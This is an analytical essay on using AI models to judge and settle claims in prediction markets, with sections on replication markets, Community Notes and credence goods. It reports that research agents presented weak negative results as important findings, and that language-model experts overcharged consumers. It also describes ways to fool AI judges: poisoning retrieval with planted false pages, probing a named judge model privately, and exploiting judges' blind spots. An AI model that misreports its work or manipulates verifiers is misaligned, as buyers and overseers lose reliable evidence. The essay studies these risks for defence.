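A rule that settles only the first group covers 47 per cent of the questions, gets 12 of them wrong and sends the other 626 to people. Settling every unanimous verdict would cover 82 per cent but allow 114 errors, more than half of the majority vote's total. Confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones very well when the vote is unanimous, but hardly at all when it is split.

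Kota worked out the rule from the same questions used to test it, so it may do somewhat worse on new questions. It would also do worse on claims from sellers who had learned which mistakes the models share.

Whether 97.87 per cent accuracy is good enough depends on the money at stake. Suppose a human check costs ten dollars and is always right. In the first group, about one verdict in 47 is wrong, so a check is worth paying for if a wrong settlement would cost more than about 470 dollars. In the second group, the threshold is about 41 dollars. A contract with millions of dollars at stake therefore needs a human check, or at least a period for disputes, however high the models' confidence.

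### Results with stronger models

The best evidence on stronger models comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Their system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and settled them in January 2026. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and gave verdicts. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

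An experienced forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each even with AI assistance. The system had made four errors. Two verdicts were the wrong way round, and two questions should have been cancelled because the required data was unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8 per cent.

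This looks much better than 83 per cent, but the questions were easier to settle. The system had drafted about 14,000 questions and kept only those that passed a series of filters. One filter required an AI agent to predict that another agent would "very certainly" be able to settle the question. The agents could also do their own research, whereas Kota's models had to work from a fixed packet. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

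A consistent weakness of the Gemini agents was that they never cancelled a question. All five cancellations came from the tiebreaker. Bosse and colleagues say that Gemini tends to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the contract allows that source. The two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on 100 or more. Changing the prompt produced more disagreement than running the same agent again, though disagreement is useful only if it exposes errors.

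If questions like Kota's also take people 13 minutes each, checking all 1,189 would take 258 hours. The escalation rule would reduce this to 136 hours.

### The developers' own figures

Chainlink and UMA, which both sell settlement services, have published results for their own systems. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports that Chainlink's system, using GPT-4o, agreed with 89.3 per cent of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Agreement was 99.7 per cent on sports questions, 85.0 on cryptocurrency questions and 84.3 on political ones. The system did poorly on questions about the order of events and on counts over time, such as how often Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin in March. Rewriting questions with explicit dates helped.

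Each of these contracts had over $100,000 in trading, so the press had probably covered most of them well. Kota adds that Chainlink didn't exclude events that GPT-4o might have seen in training.

UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot publishes recommendations on live Polymarket contracts but doesn't settle them. UMA (2025) reported that the bot was about 78 per cent accurate across more than 3,000 contracts, compared with about 60 per cent for the prototype described in UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025). Its accuracy was 99.3 per cent on sports and asset prices. On contracts about how often somebody will say a particular word, it was 72 per cent, excluding those that the oracle ruled "too early" to settle.

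Leaving out the "too early" rulings and the even splits raises the overall figure to 95 per cent. UMA attributes much of the gap to the bot's caution, so many of its errors would presumably delay a payment rather than cause a wrong one. But a judge that decides when to pay has to recognise when it is too early to do so, so 78 per cent is a fairer measure of the whole job.

Each question passes through three layers, as UMA (2025) explains in a later post. A router sends questions about prices and scores to a program that queries an exchange or sports database, and sends other questions to an AI search service. An overseer then checks the answer and rejects it if Polymarket's price implies at least an 85 per cent chance of the opposite outcome. After four failed attempts, the bot answers "too early" and waits five minutes before trying again.

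The price check catches bad data, but it makes the bot depend partly on the traders whose bets it would settle. Someone who pushed the price far enough could block a correct answer. The bot also starts only after a person has proposed an answer, and that proposal suggests that the event is over. Its accuracy without these two kinds of human help is unknown.

Kota puts the cost at about half a cent per question, though the UMA post cited for that figure doesn't contain it. Even if the real cost were a hundred times higher, it would be far less than the cost of 13 minutes of a person's time.

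UMA compares the bot with human proposers, 98.2 per cent of whose proposals go undisputed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this figure as the accuracy of human answers, but an undisputed answer may still be wrong, particularly on a small contract where a dispute isn't worth the bond. UMA's stated policy is that AI should propose answers and people should have the final say. Chainlink is going further for subjective questions with a system that combines several AI models, data providers and market orders, but its announcement, *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* (2026), gives no accuracy figures.

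### Agreement with UMA's voters

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* tested five models on 259 Polymarket contracts that traders had disputed and UMA had settled. Each model ran three times with web search and instructions to use only information from before the ruling. The study counted each model's majority answer.

| Model | Agreed with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
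| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These figures measure agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong. One disputed contract was on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and the voters ruled "no". A model that called the outfit a suit would be wrong by this measure.

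Many of the other disputes may have been easy to settle by the time of the vote. According to UMA, over 80 per cent of disputes are about whether somebody proposed an answer too early, so the facts may have become clear during the dispute. Instructing a model to ignore later reports of the result also doesn't guarantee that it will.

Running the same model repeatedly did little to reveal where it disagreed with UMA's voters. Qwen Max disagreed with them on 28 contracts, and on at least 18 of those it gave the same answer three times.

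The models were much worse at predicting from a contract's wording whether traders would dispute it. On a balanced set of 1,098 contracts, where guessing would be right half the time, Claude scored 57 per cent and GPT-4o 40 per cent, and no model scored above 60 per cent. The researchers conclude that disputes come mostly from confusing events rather than confusing text. Another possible explanation is that these models are bad at spotting ambiguity, in which case an exchange couldn't rely on them to review its contracts before trading begins.

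### When AI also wrote the claim

In all these tests, the judges ruled on events in the world. A market for AI-generated claims would often use one model to judge another model's work, and the judge's average accuracy could then be very misleading.

In Kota's data, DeepSeek answered 209 questions wrongly, and Llama made the same mistake on 161 of them (77 per cent). If a buyer had used Llama to check DeepSeek's answers, it would have confirmed those 161 errors. A judge with the same accuracy as Llama but independent errors would have confirmed about 39. The buyer needs to know how often the judge catches this particular producer's mistakes, and she can measure that only on claims whose truth she already knows.

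Judges may also favour work that resembles their own. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. A producer could benefit unintentionally by using the same model as the judge. Rewriting every claim in a standard format before judging it would hide differences in style but would not remove a shared misconception.

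A seller can tailor its answers to the judge. In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that several widely used models sometimes accepted answers that contained no solution, even when asked to compare them with a reference solution. Training a producer on a judge's verdicts would reward it for finding such weaknesses. Developers can retrain a judge to correct the weaknesses they know about, but this doesn't show how many remain.

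Finally, a seller can plant evidence for the judge to find. In a study presented in 2025, Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to collections of millions of documents. Models that searched those collections gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90 per cent of the time. The open web is harder to control, because a search engine has to rank the false page highly and major news events generate many genuine reports. But for a claim about a little-known program or a small company, the seller's own pages might be most of the available evidence.

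A vote among models gives little protection if they all read the same false page. Kota discusses this risk without testing it, and suggests that the page might fail to convince one of the three models, which would split the vote and send the question to a person. Gemini's tendency to rely on search snippets is a reason to doubt this. Independent searches would give more protection, as would limiting the judge to sources that are hard to falsify.

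### Fixing the model in the contract

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, argues in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that a contract's creator should choose a specific language model version, the exact prompt and the permitted sources, and record them on a blockchain before trading starts. At settlement, that model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid.

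The publisher, a16z crypto, has a financial interest in the subject. It belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, and its *What happens when markets become computers?* refers to "our investment in Kalshi". Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain projects. The article reports no measurements.

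The strongest argument for settlement by language model is predictability. Nobody could add a note during a dispute, as Polymarket did for the contract on Strategy's bitcoin sale, and the model would have no bets in the market. Traders could test the model on similar past cases before risking money. The drawback is that nobody could correct an honest mistake in a contract's wording, which is presumably what many of the 1,549 clarifications were for.

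Using a fixed model as the judge wouldn't settle what an ambiguous contract ought to mean. Hall's opening example is Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A model would have had to choose between official information and credible reporting, just as the people who voted on the market's resolution did.

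Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that traders can allow for them: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." That may satisfy traders, but the price would reflect the model's expected verdict rather than the truth, as it would with any fallible oracle.

Naming the judge can also make it easier for a seller to get a false claim accepted. If she can run the named model herself, she can test a hundred versions of the claim in private and pay the submission fee only for one that passes. When the judge is secret, she must pay for each attempt, so the fee can discourage her from trying many versions, just as it discourages random attempts at a test suite.

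Even a named model's answers may not be fully predictable. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that language models aren't designed to give the same answer twice. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on only 64 per cent of the UMA disputes. The contract would therefore have to specify how many times to run the model and how to combine the answers. It would also have to preserve the web pages the model used, since a search a day later could return different ones.

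Before a long contract settles, a company may withdraw the model chosen to judge it. If the model's files are public, anyone can keep a copy, but sellers will be using newer and stronger models to write the claims that the old model judges.

A contract could instead fix the rules, the sources and a list of several models, then draw the judge from that list at random after the seller has submitted the claim. Text written to persuade one model would then work reliably only if the others had the same weakness, and the error correlations suggest that shared weaknesses are fairly common. Hall recommends starting with low-stakes contracts. That would limit the damage from mistakes but would be a poor test of resistance to manipulation, since few people will work hard to deceive a judge over small sums.

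## Claims with no reliable verifier

A contract can always name a judge, and the judge will always return a verdict. But for some claims, no model, committee or vote has better access to the truth than the traders do. There are five common reasons for this, and each calls for a different substitute:

| Why there is no verifier | An AI system's claim | Best available substitute | What the substitute measures |
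|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome comes too late | This new concrete will last a hundred years | Accelerated ageing tests, plus forecasters with a good record | Performance under heat, and skill on shorter questions |
| The claim is about what would have happened otherwise | This policy will lower unemployment | A lottery that decides which places get the policy | The average effect in the places that took part |
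| It says that nothing is wrong anywhere | This AI system is safe | A standing reward for demonstrating a failure | How hard failures are to find for that reward |
| Experts dispute what would count as a test | Photographs of crowds make people more generous | A replication whose design both sides accept in advance | Whether the result recurs under that design |
| It turns on values or private experience | Two more months of life aren't worth this drug's nausea | The patient's own informed judgement or, in public disputes, agreement between opponents | What people endorse |

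A claim can belong in several rows. For example, whether an AI system is safe depends partly on how much risk people will accept, which is a question of values.

### Outcomes that come too late

Engineers heat samples of the concrete to estimate within a few years how it will age over a century. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions double in speed with every ten degrees. A sample at 60 degrees would then age 16 times as fast as one at 20 degrees, and a test of six and a quarter years would stand in for a hundred. But if reactions become only 1.5 times as fast with every ten degrees, the same test covers about 32 years, so the buyer still has to trust the conversion.

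A contract could instead settle in five years on the probability a panel of engineers assigns at that time, or on the last report from the traders, as in self-resolving markets. In both cases, traders forecast an opinion about the concrete.

Forecasters' past accuracy gives some reason to trust such opinions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. They were made hours to years in advance, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over a century. Someone who predicts next year's elections well may know nothing about slow corrosion.

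### Conditional markets

To find out whether a policy will work, a government could open two markets, one on the result if it adopts the policy and one on the result if it doesn't, but only one of them can settle. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that in futarchy, a proposal to make decisions with prediction markets, the organisers close the market on a policy they don't adopt because the outcome it covers can never occur.

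The difference between the two prices looks like the effect of the policy, but it may be something else. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a health programme that works but is politically possible only when many people are dying. Suppose severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely:

| | Severe outbreak | Mild outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 without the programme | 100 | 20 |
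| Deaths per 100,000 with the programme | 70 | 14 |
| Chance that the government adopts it | 90% | 10% |

The programme prevents 30 per cent of deaths whether the outbreak is severe (70 deaths instead of 100) or mild (14 instead of 20). If the government adopts it, there is a 90 per cent chance that the outbreak is severe, so traders should expect 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 14 = 64.4 deaths. If the government doesn't adopt it, that chance is 10 per cent, so they should expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but an official who reads the difference as the programme's effect will wrongly conclude that it more than doubles deaths.

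The error arises because the government's choice will depend on information traders don't have yet. If traders already knew the outbreak was severe, the prices would be 70 and 100, and the comparison would be fair. A policy that governments adopt only when they expect a recession could look harmful for the same reason.

A lottery solves this problem. Suppose the government promises to decide one case in ten by coin toss, and the contracts pay only in those cases. The coin is as likely to pick the programme in a mild outbreak as in a severe one, so the prices should be 42 with the programme and 60 without it. But all trades are then cancelled in nine markets out of ten, so the sponsor must offer ten times as much in the tenth to keep the expected reward for research the same. A national government also gets only one chance to introduce a policy everywhere, though it could draw lots among regions.

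### Why every option needs a chance

In a decision market, the organiser opens one market for each option, uses the prices to choose an option, observes its result, and cancels the trades in all the other markets (*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, 2024). Because the prices determine the choice, traders have a reason to influence it, as the hospital's forecaster did in Hudson's example.

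Suppose a charity will adopt whichever of two training programmes has the higher price. Programme A trades at 0.50, which is its true chance of success. Programme B trades at 0.60, but one trader knows that it has only a 10 per cent chance of success. If she pushes B's price down to 0.10, the charity picks A and cancels her trade, so she earns nothing. If she pushes it down only to 0.51, the charity still picks B, and she expects to earn 0.17*b* under the logarithmic rule. The charity then adopts a programme with a 10 per cent chance of success instead of one with a 50 per cent chance.

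According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the choice can gain by steering it to a worse option.

The remedy is to choose an option at random, giving the best-looking one a high probability and every other a small one. The organiser then divides each payment by the chosen option's probability. If B has a 5 per cent chance after the trader reports honestly, her trade counts only one time in 20, but it pays 20 times as much. Her expected gain from honesty is therefore 0.55*b*, the same as in an ordinary market on B, and stopping at 0.51 still earns only 0.17*b*. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows more generally that a forecaster who considers only the current report expects the same payment as from separate ordinary markets. The correction can't work for an option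 with no chance of selection, because reports about it can't affect anyone's pay.

This honesty requires the charity, one time in 20, to adopt a programme that it now believes will probably fail. With *b* at 100 dollars, the trader must also be able to pay about 3,600 dollars if B is drawn and succeeds. A company choosing between two web pages could accept these conditions, but it's hard to imagine a finance minister accepting them for the national budget.

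### Claims that a system is safe

The claim that an AI system is safe, like the claim that a program has no security hole, covers more cases than anyone can test. Random tests can give an upper bound on its failure rate. If 3,000 test conversations produce no failure, a buyer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 would fail, provided the tests resemble real use. A system that handles a million conversations a day could still fail in up to 1,000 of them. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their questions at random.

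A market could bet on whether anybody will demonstrate a failure in a system within a year. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the system has a serious flaw, and people looking for the flaw would find it 40 per cent of the time. The contract on "no failure found" should trade at 88 cents, although the chance that the system has no serious flaw is only 70 per cent. If nobody finds a failure, the chance of a flaw falls from 30 to about 20 per cent.

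The seller can make the system look safer by discouraging the search. With a small reward and restricted access, the searchers might find the flaw only 5 per cent of the time. The contract would then trade at 98.5 cents, and a year without a discovery would lower the estimated chance of a flaw by only about one percentage point. A buyer should therefore ask how large the reward was, how many people tried for it, and what access they had.

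### The experimenter's regress

A demonstration can settle a claim that a flaw exists, but in some sciences even a demonstration leads to a dispute. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, but other researchers built detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves strong enough to detect, or the new detectors didn't work. Physicists could test a detector by checking whether it finds waves that are really there, but they need a working detector to know whether the waves are there. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied the dispute, called this circle the experimenter's regress.

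The two sides can escape the regress if they agree on a separate way to test the equipment, such as feeding it an artificial signal. Agreeing on a test is harder when an experiment depends on skill or interpretation. In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) notes that verification is strongest for self-contained computations and weakens as claims depend more on skill or interpretation.

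The social sciences face the same problem on a large scale. SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested ways to judge the credibility of published research and reported its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion of a statistically significant result with the same pattern, 49.3 per cent of the papers replicated. The median effect was also smaller, with a correlation of 0.10 in the replications against 0.25 in the originals.

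The researchers first had to decide what would count as repeating a study. If an American study from 2009 showed people a picture of President Obama, a repeat could show Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why the picture mattered, which may itself be in dispute.

The replication researchers also had to decide what counts as success. Thirteen criteria gave replication rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent, partly because some criteria suited only some of the papers. The lowest rate came from asking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, so a much larger effect in the new study would count as a failure. The highest came from combining the old and new data, which lets the original result count towards its own confirmation. A market on these replications could therefore have paid "yes"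 on fewer than three papers in ten or on about three in four, depending on which criterion the contract specified.

Other kinds of checking don't remove the ambiguity. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that at least five analysts per paper reanalysed the original data from 100 papers, each in their own way. Their conclusions matched the original in 74 per cent of cases, but their estimates fell within a narrow range of the original estimate in only 34 per cent. Across SCORE, measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

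### Replication markets

A full replication can take months, so researchers have tried using markets to predict the results. Participants trade contracts that pay if a study replicates by a stated criterion. In an early test, the market correctly predicted 71 per cent of the results, compared with 58 per cent for a simple survey, according to The Psychologist.

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports two rounds of betting on whether classic psychology experiments would replicate, with 64 traders in the first round and 50 in the second. Each trader was given 50 dollars to bet. The average price implied that 70 per cent of the experiments would replicate, but only 16 of the 28 (57 per cent) did. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the results, with an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.69. Earlier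 markets combined had a stronger correlation, 0.58, and overestimated the replication rate by a similar amount, 14 percentage points.

SCORE used two methods to forecast whether about 3,000 papers would replicate, and checked the forecasts against 37 replications. Its markets classified 73 per cent of the 37 correctly, and groups that discussed each paper before giving their forecasts classified 68 per cent correctly, according to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. The difference is about two papers, which is weak evidence about which method is better. With so few tests, the markets' real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 85 per cent.

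The markets may not add much to the numbers already in the paper. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares market prices with predictive power, a statistical estimate of the chance of replication that needs no traders. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. Predictive power scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, both not far below 0.25. A sponsor could reasonably start with predictive power, which is free.

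Software has had mixed success. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, found that SCORE's automated systems could not tell findings that replicate from those that don't. Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports better results from a public competition that ended in August 2026:

| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between top- and bottom-rated fifths |
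|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

The scores somewhat overstate the teams' performance because they use each team's best model in each round, chosen after the results were known. In the third round, 61 per cent of the top-rated claims replicated. Ratings that accurate can help a buyer decide which claims to test, but they can't replace the tests.

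Combining people and software may help. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets in which researchers traded with software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. According to Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), the test covered 30 findings and 97 researchers, and the market with only software agents predicted that all 30 findings would replicate. A market that makes the same prediction for every finding can't help anyone choose between them.

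Most of these forecasts concern papers that people wrote before language models were in common use. Traders know from experience that findings with small samples or surprising results are less likely to replicate. An AI system can produce a paper with neither, and nobody has a comparable record of which AI-generated findings replicate.

### Experts who already know the answer

A buyer of AI-run research could ask someone who has spent months on the same question to judge the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then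 graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers. The papers got overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6, with reviewer confidence of 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They spent less than half of their budget for model use and presented weak negative results as important findings. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

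Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The low grades probably weren't just prejudice, since AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same objections and had never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. But both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the human reviewers would have recognised a good one. A later study could give reviewers an AI-written paper and a human-written one on the same question without revealing which is which.

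Ordinary peer review avoids some of this bias but is much less consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

### Values and private experience

The authors graded significance as well as quality, and no experiment can settle how important a result is. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes recording such judgements separately from verification, as "valuation". Verification covers whether the evidence supports a claim, while valuation covers whether the work is useful or important, and to whom.

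The claim that two more months of life aren't worth a drug's nausea can be separated in the same way. A clinical trial can estimate how much longer patients live and how many report nausea. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the patient wants from those months and how bad the nausea feels to her. Her judgement, once she knows the trial's results, is the best guide available, though it may change after the first dose.

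Paying patients for particular answers would make their reports less useful. A trial that randomly assigns patients a drug or a placebo can show whether the drug changes what they report, but it can't confirm that two patients who both rate their nausea at seven out of ten feel the same thing.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Public disputes often mix values with facts, and the judgement can't be left to one person. The social network X handles some of these disputes through Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

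The system predicts each rating as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

where *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) explains that the remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. It is the part of a note's support that the raters' viewpoints can't explain. The system works out viewpoints from past ratings, so nobody has to declare a political party.

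Suppose 80 raters belong to camp A and 20 to camp B, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and all are equally generous. Fitting the formula exactly then makes *μ* + *i*ₙ the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates:

| Note | Approval in A | Approval in B | Approval overall | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, flatters A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.50 |
| True, uncontroversial | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
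| True, embarrasses B | 95% | 25% | 81% | 0.60 |
| False, but both camps believe it | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

A majority vote would rank the flattering falsehood above the uncontroversial truth because camp A has more raters. The bridging rule corrects that, but it also ranks a shared misconception above everything else and may hide a true note that one side dislikes. Agreement between opponents with opposing biases is good evidence unless both sides make the same mistake.

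The record of Community Notes so far is encouraging. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues found 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. That study covers only one subject, and its notes date from before AI systems could write them. It also doesn't measure how many accurate notes never got enough agreement to appear.

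X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025, but people still rate the notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at the company, report that the number of helpful notes per day has since risen by 86 per cent. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X showed, but its notes received 22 per cent of all ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI-written ones.

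AI notes also did better in an outside test. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored significantly higher.

These results show that AI systems can write notes that people with different views find helpful. Helpfulness may become a less reliable sign of accuracy as the AI writers get better at winning ratings. The company trains its writer partly on ratings and has it delete notes that early ratings suggest will fail. X also lets an AI writer submit more notes if its earlier ones did well. A net success rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. This saves raters' time, but it rewards convincing notes whether or not they are accurate. Specialists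 could test whether the 97 per cent figure still holds by checking a random sample of the AI notes that passed.

### Goods that buyers can't judge even after use

Someone who reads a false claim may never find out that it was false. Economists call products and services credence goods when buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. A driver who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs, but not whether replacing a cheap cable would have fixed it. Much AI-generated advice is a credence good, because the client sees what happened after following it but not what would have happened otherwise.

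*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied such markets with people and language models. Each market had four experts and four consumers. A consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either. A solved problem was worth 10 to the consumer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

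Without any rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment. It works half the time, so a consumer should buy at a price of 3, where she expects to gain 2, but not at a price of 4, where she expects to gain only 1. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both roles, the experts charged too much and no consumer bought anything. Requiring experts to charge for the treatment they actually gave didn't help. The models traded only when experts had to solve the consumer's problem.

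Markets with human experts and consumers generally worked better, because people trusted more and many experts were more honest than self-interest alone would make them. Human consumers were less willing to approach AI experts unless the experts were liable for the result. The AI experts still earned considerably more than human ones, at the consumers' expense, so a business has a reason to use them even if its customers are worse off.

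In another version, human experts could choose a goal for an AI system and let it act for them. Many chose to maximise the combined earnings of expert and consumer. When consumers could see the goal, they went to those experts, and these markets outperformed the all-human ones even without other rules. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden.

Disclosing a seller's instructions is therefore a promising substitute when nobody can check the advice. It shows what the seller's system has been told to do, but not whether a given answer is right. Consumers in the experiment could trust the disclosure because the researcher controlled it, but a real buyer would need someone to confirm that the seller runs the system with those instructions. The model is also old now, and newer ones may set better prices. Liability is even harder to extend to the claims in this section, because a court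 would have to know whether the advice had worked.

### Certificates that the seller pays for

Buyers of credence goods often rely on a certificate, such as a mechanic's licence, a journal's acceptance or a credit rating. Lovén compares scientific publishing with credit ratings because the party being judged often pays in both. A company pays an agency to rate its bonds, and researchers often pay a journal a fee to publish an open-access paper.

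Certificates can stay informative despite this conflict of interest. Corporate bond ratings did so for three decades after issuers began paying for them, because agencies needed to protect their reputations. Ratings failed for the complex mortgage products behind the 2008 financial crisis. Lovén attributes the failure to three conditions: the products were complicated enough for sellers to shop among agencies, fees during the boom outweighed the agencies' concern for their reputations, and regulations required ratings whether or not they were accurate.

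Shopping for reviewers can by itself make approval much less reliable. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving a false claim. A seller who can ask all three and hide the rejections will get at least one approval 49 per cent of the time. If she has to disclose every review she asked for, the buyer will see one approval and two rejections in most of those cases.

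Science already has complicated products, author fees and journals that will publish almost anything for money, but Lovén thinks it doesn't yet have a rule that forces readers or funders to rely on certificates regardless of their accuracy. He proposes that funders, not authors, pay for verification, and that they accept certificates only from organisations that outsiders regularly audit for accuracy. Such audits are needed. When researchers checked the articles with open-data badges in one journal issue, they could fully reproduce only one in fourteen.
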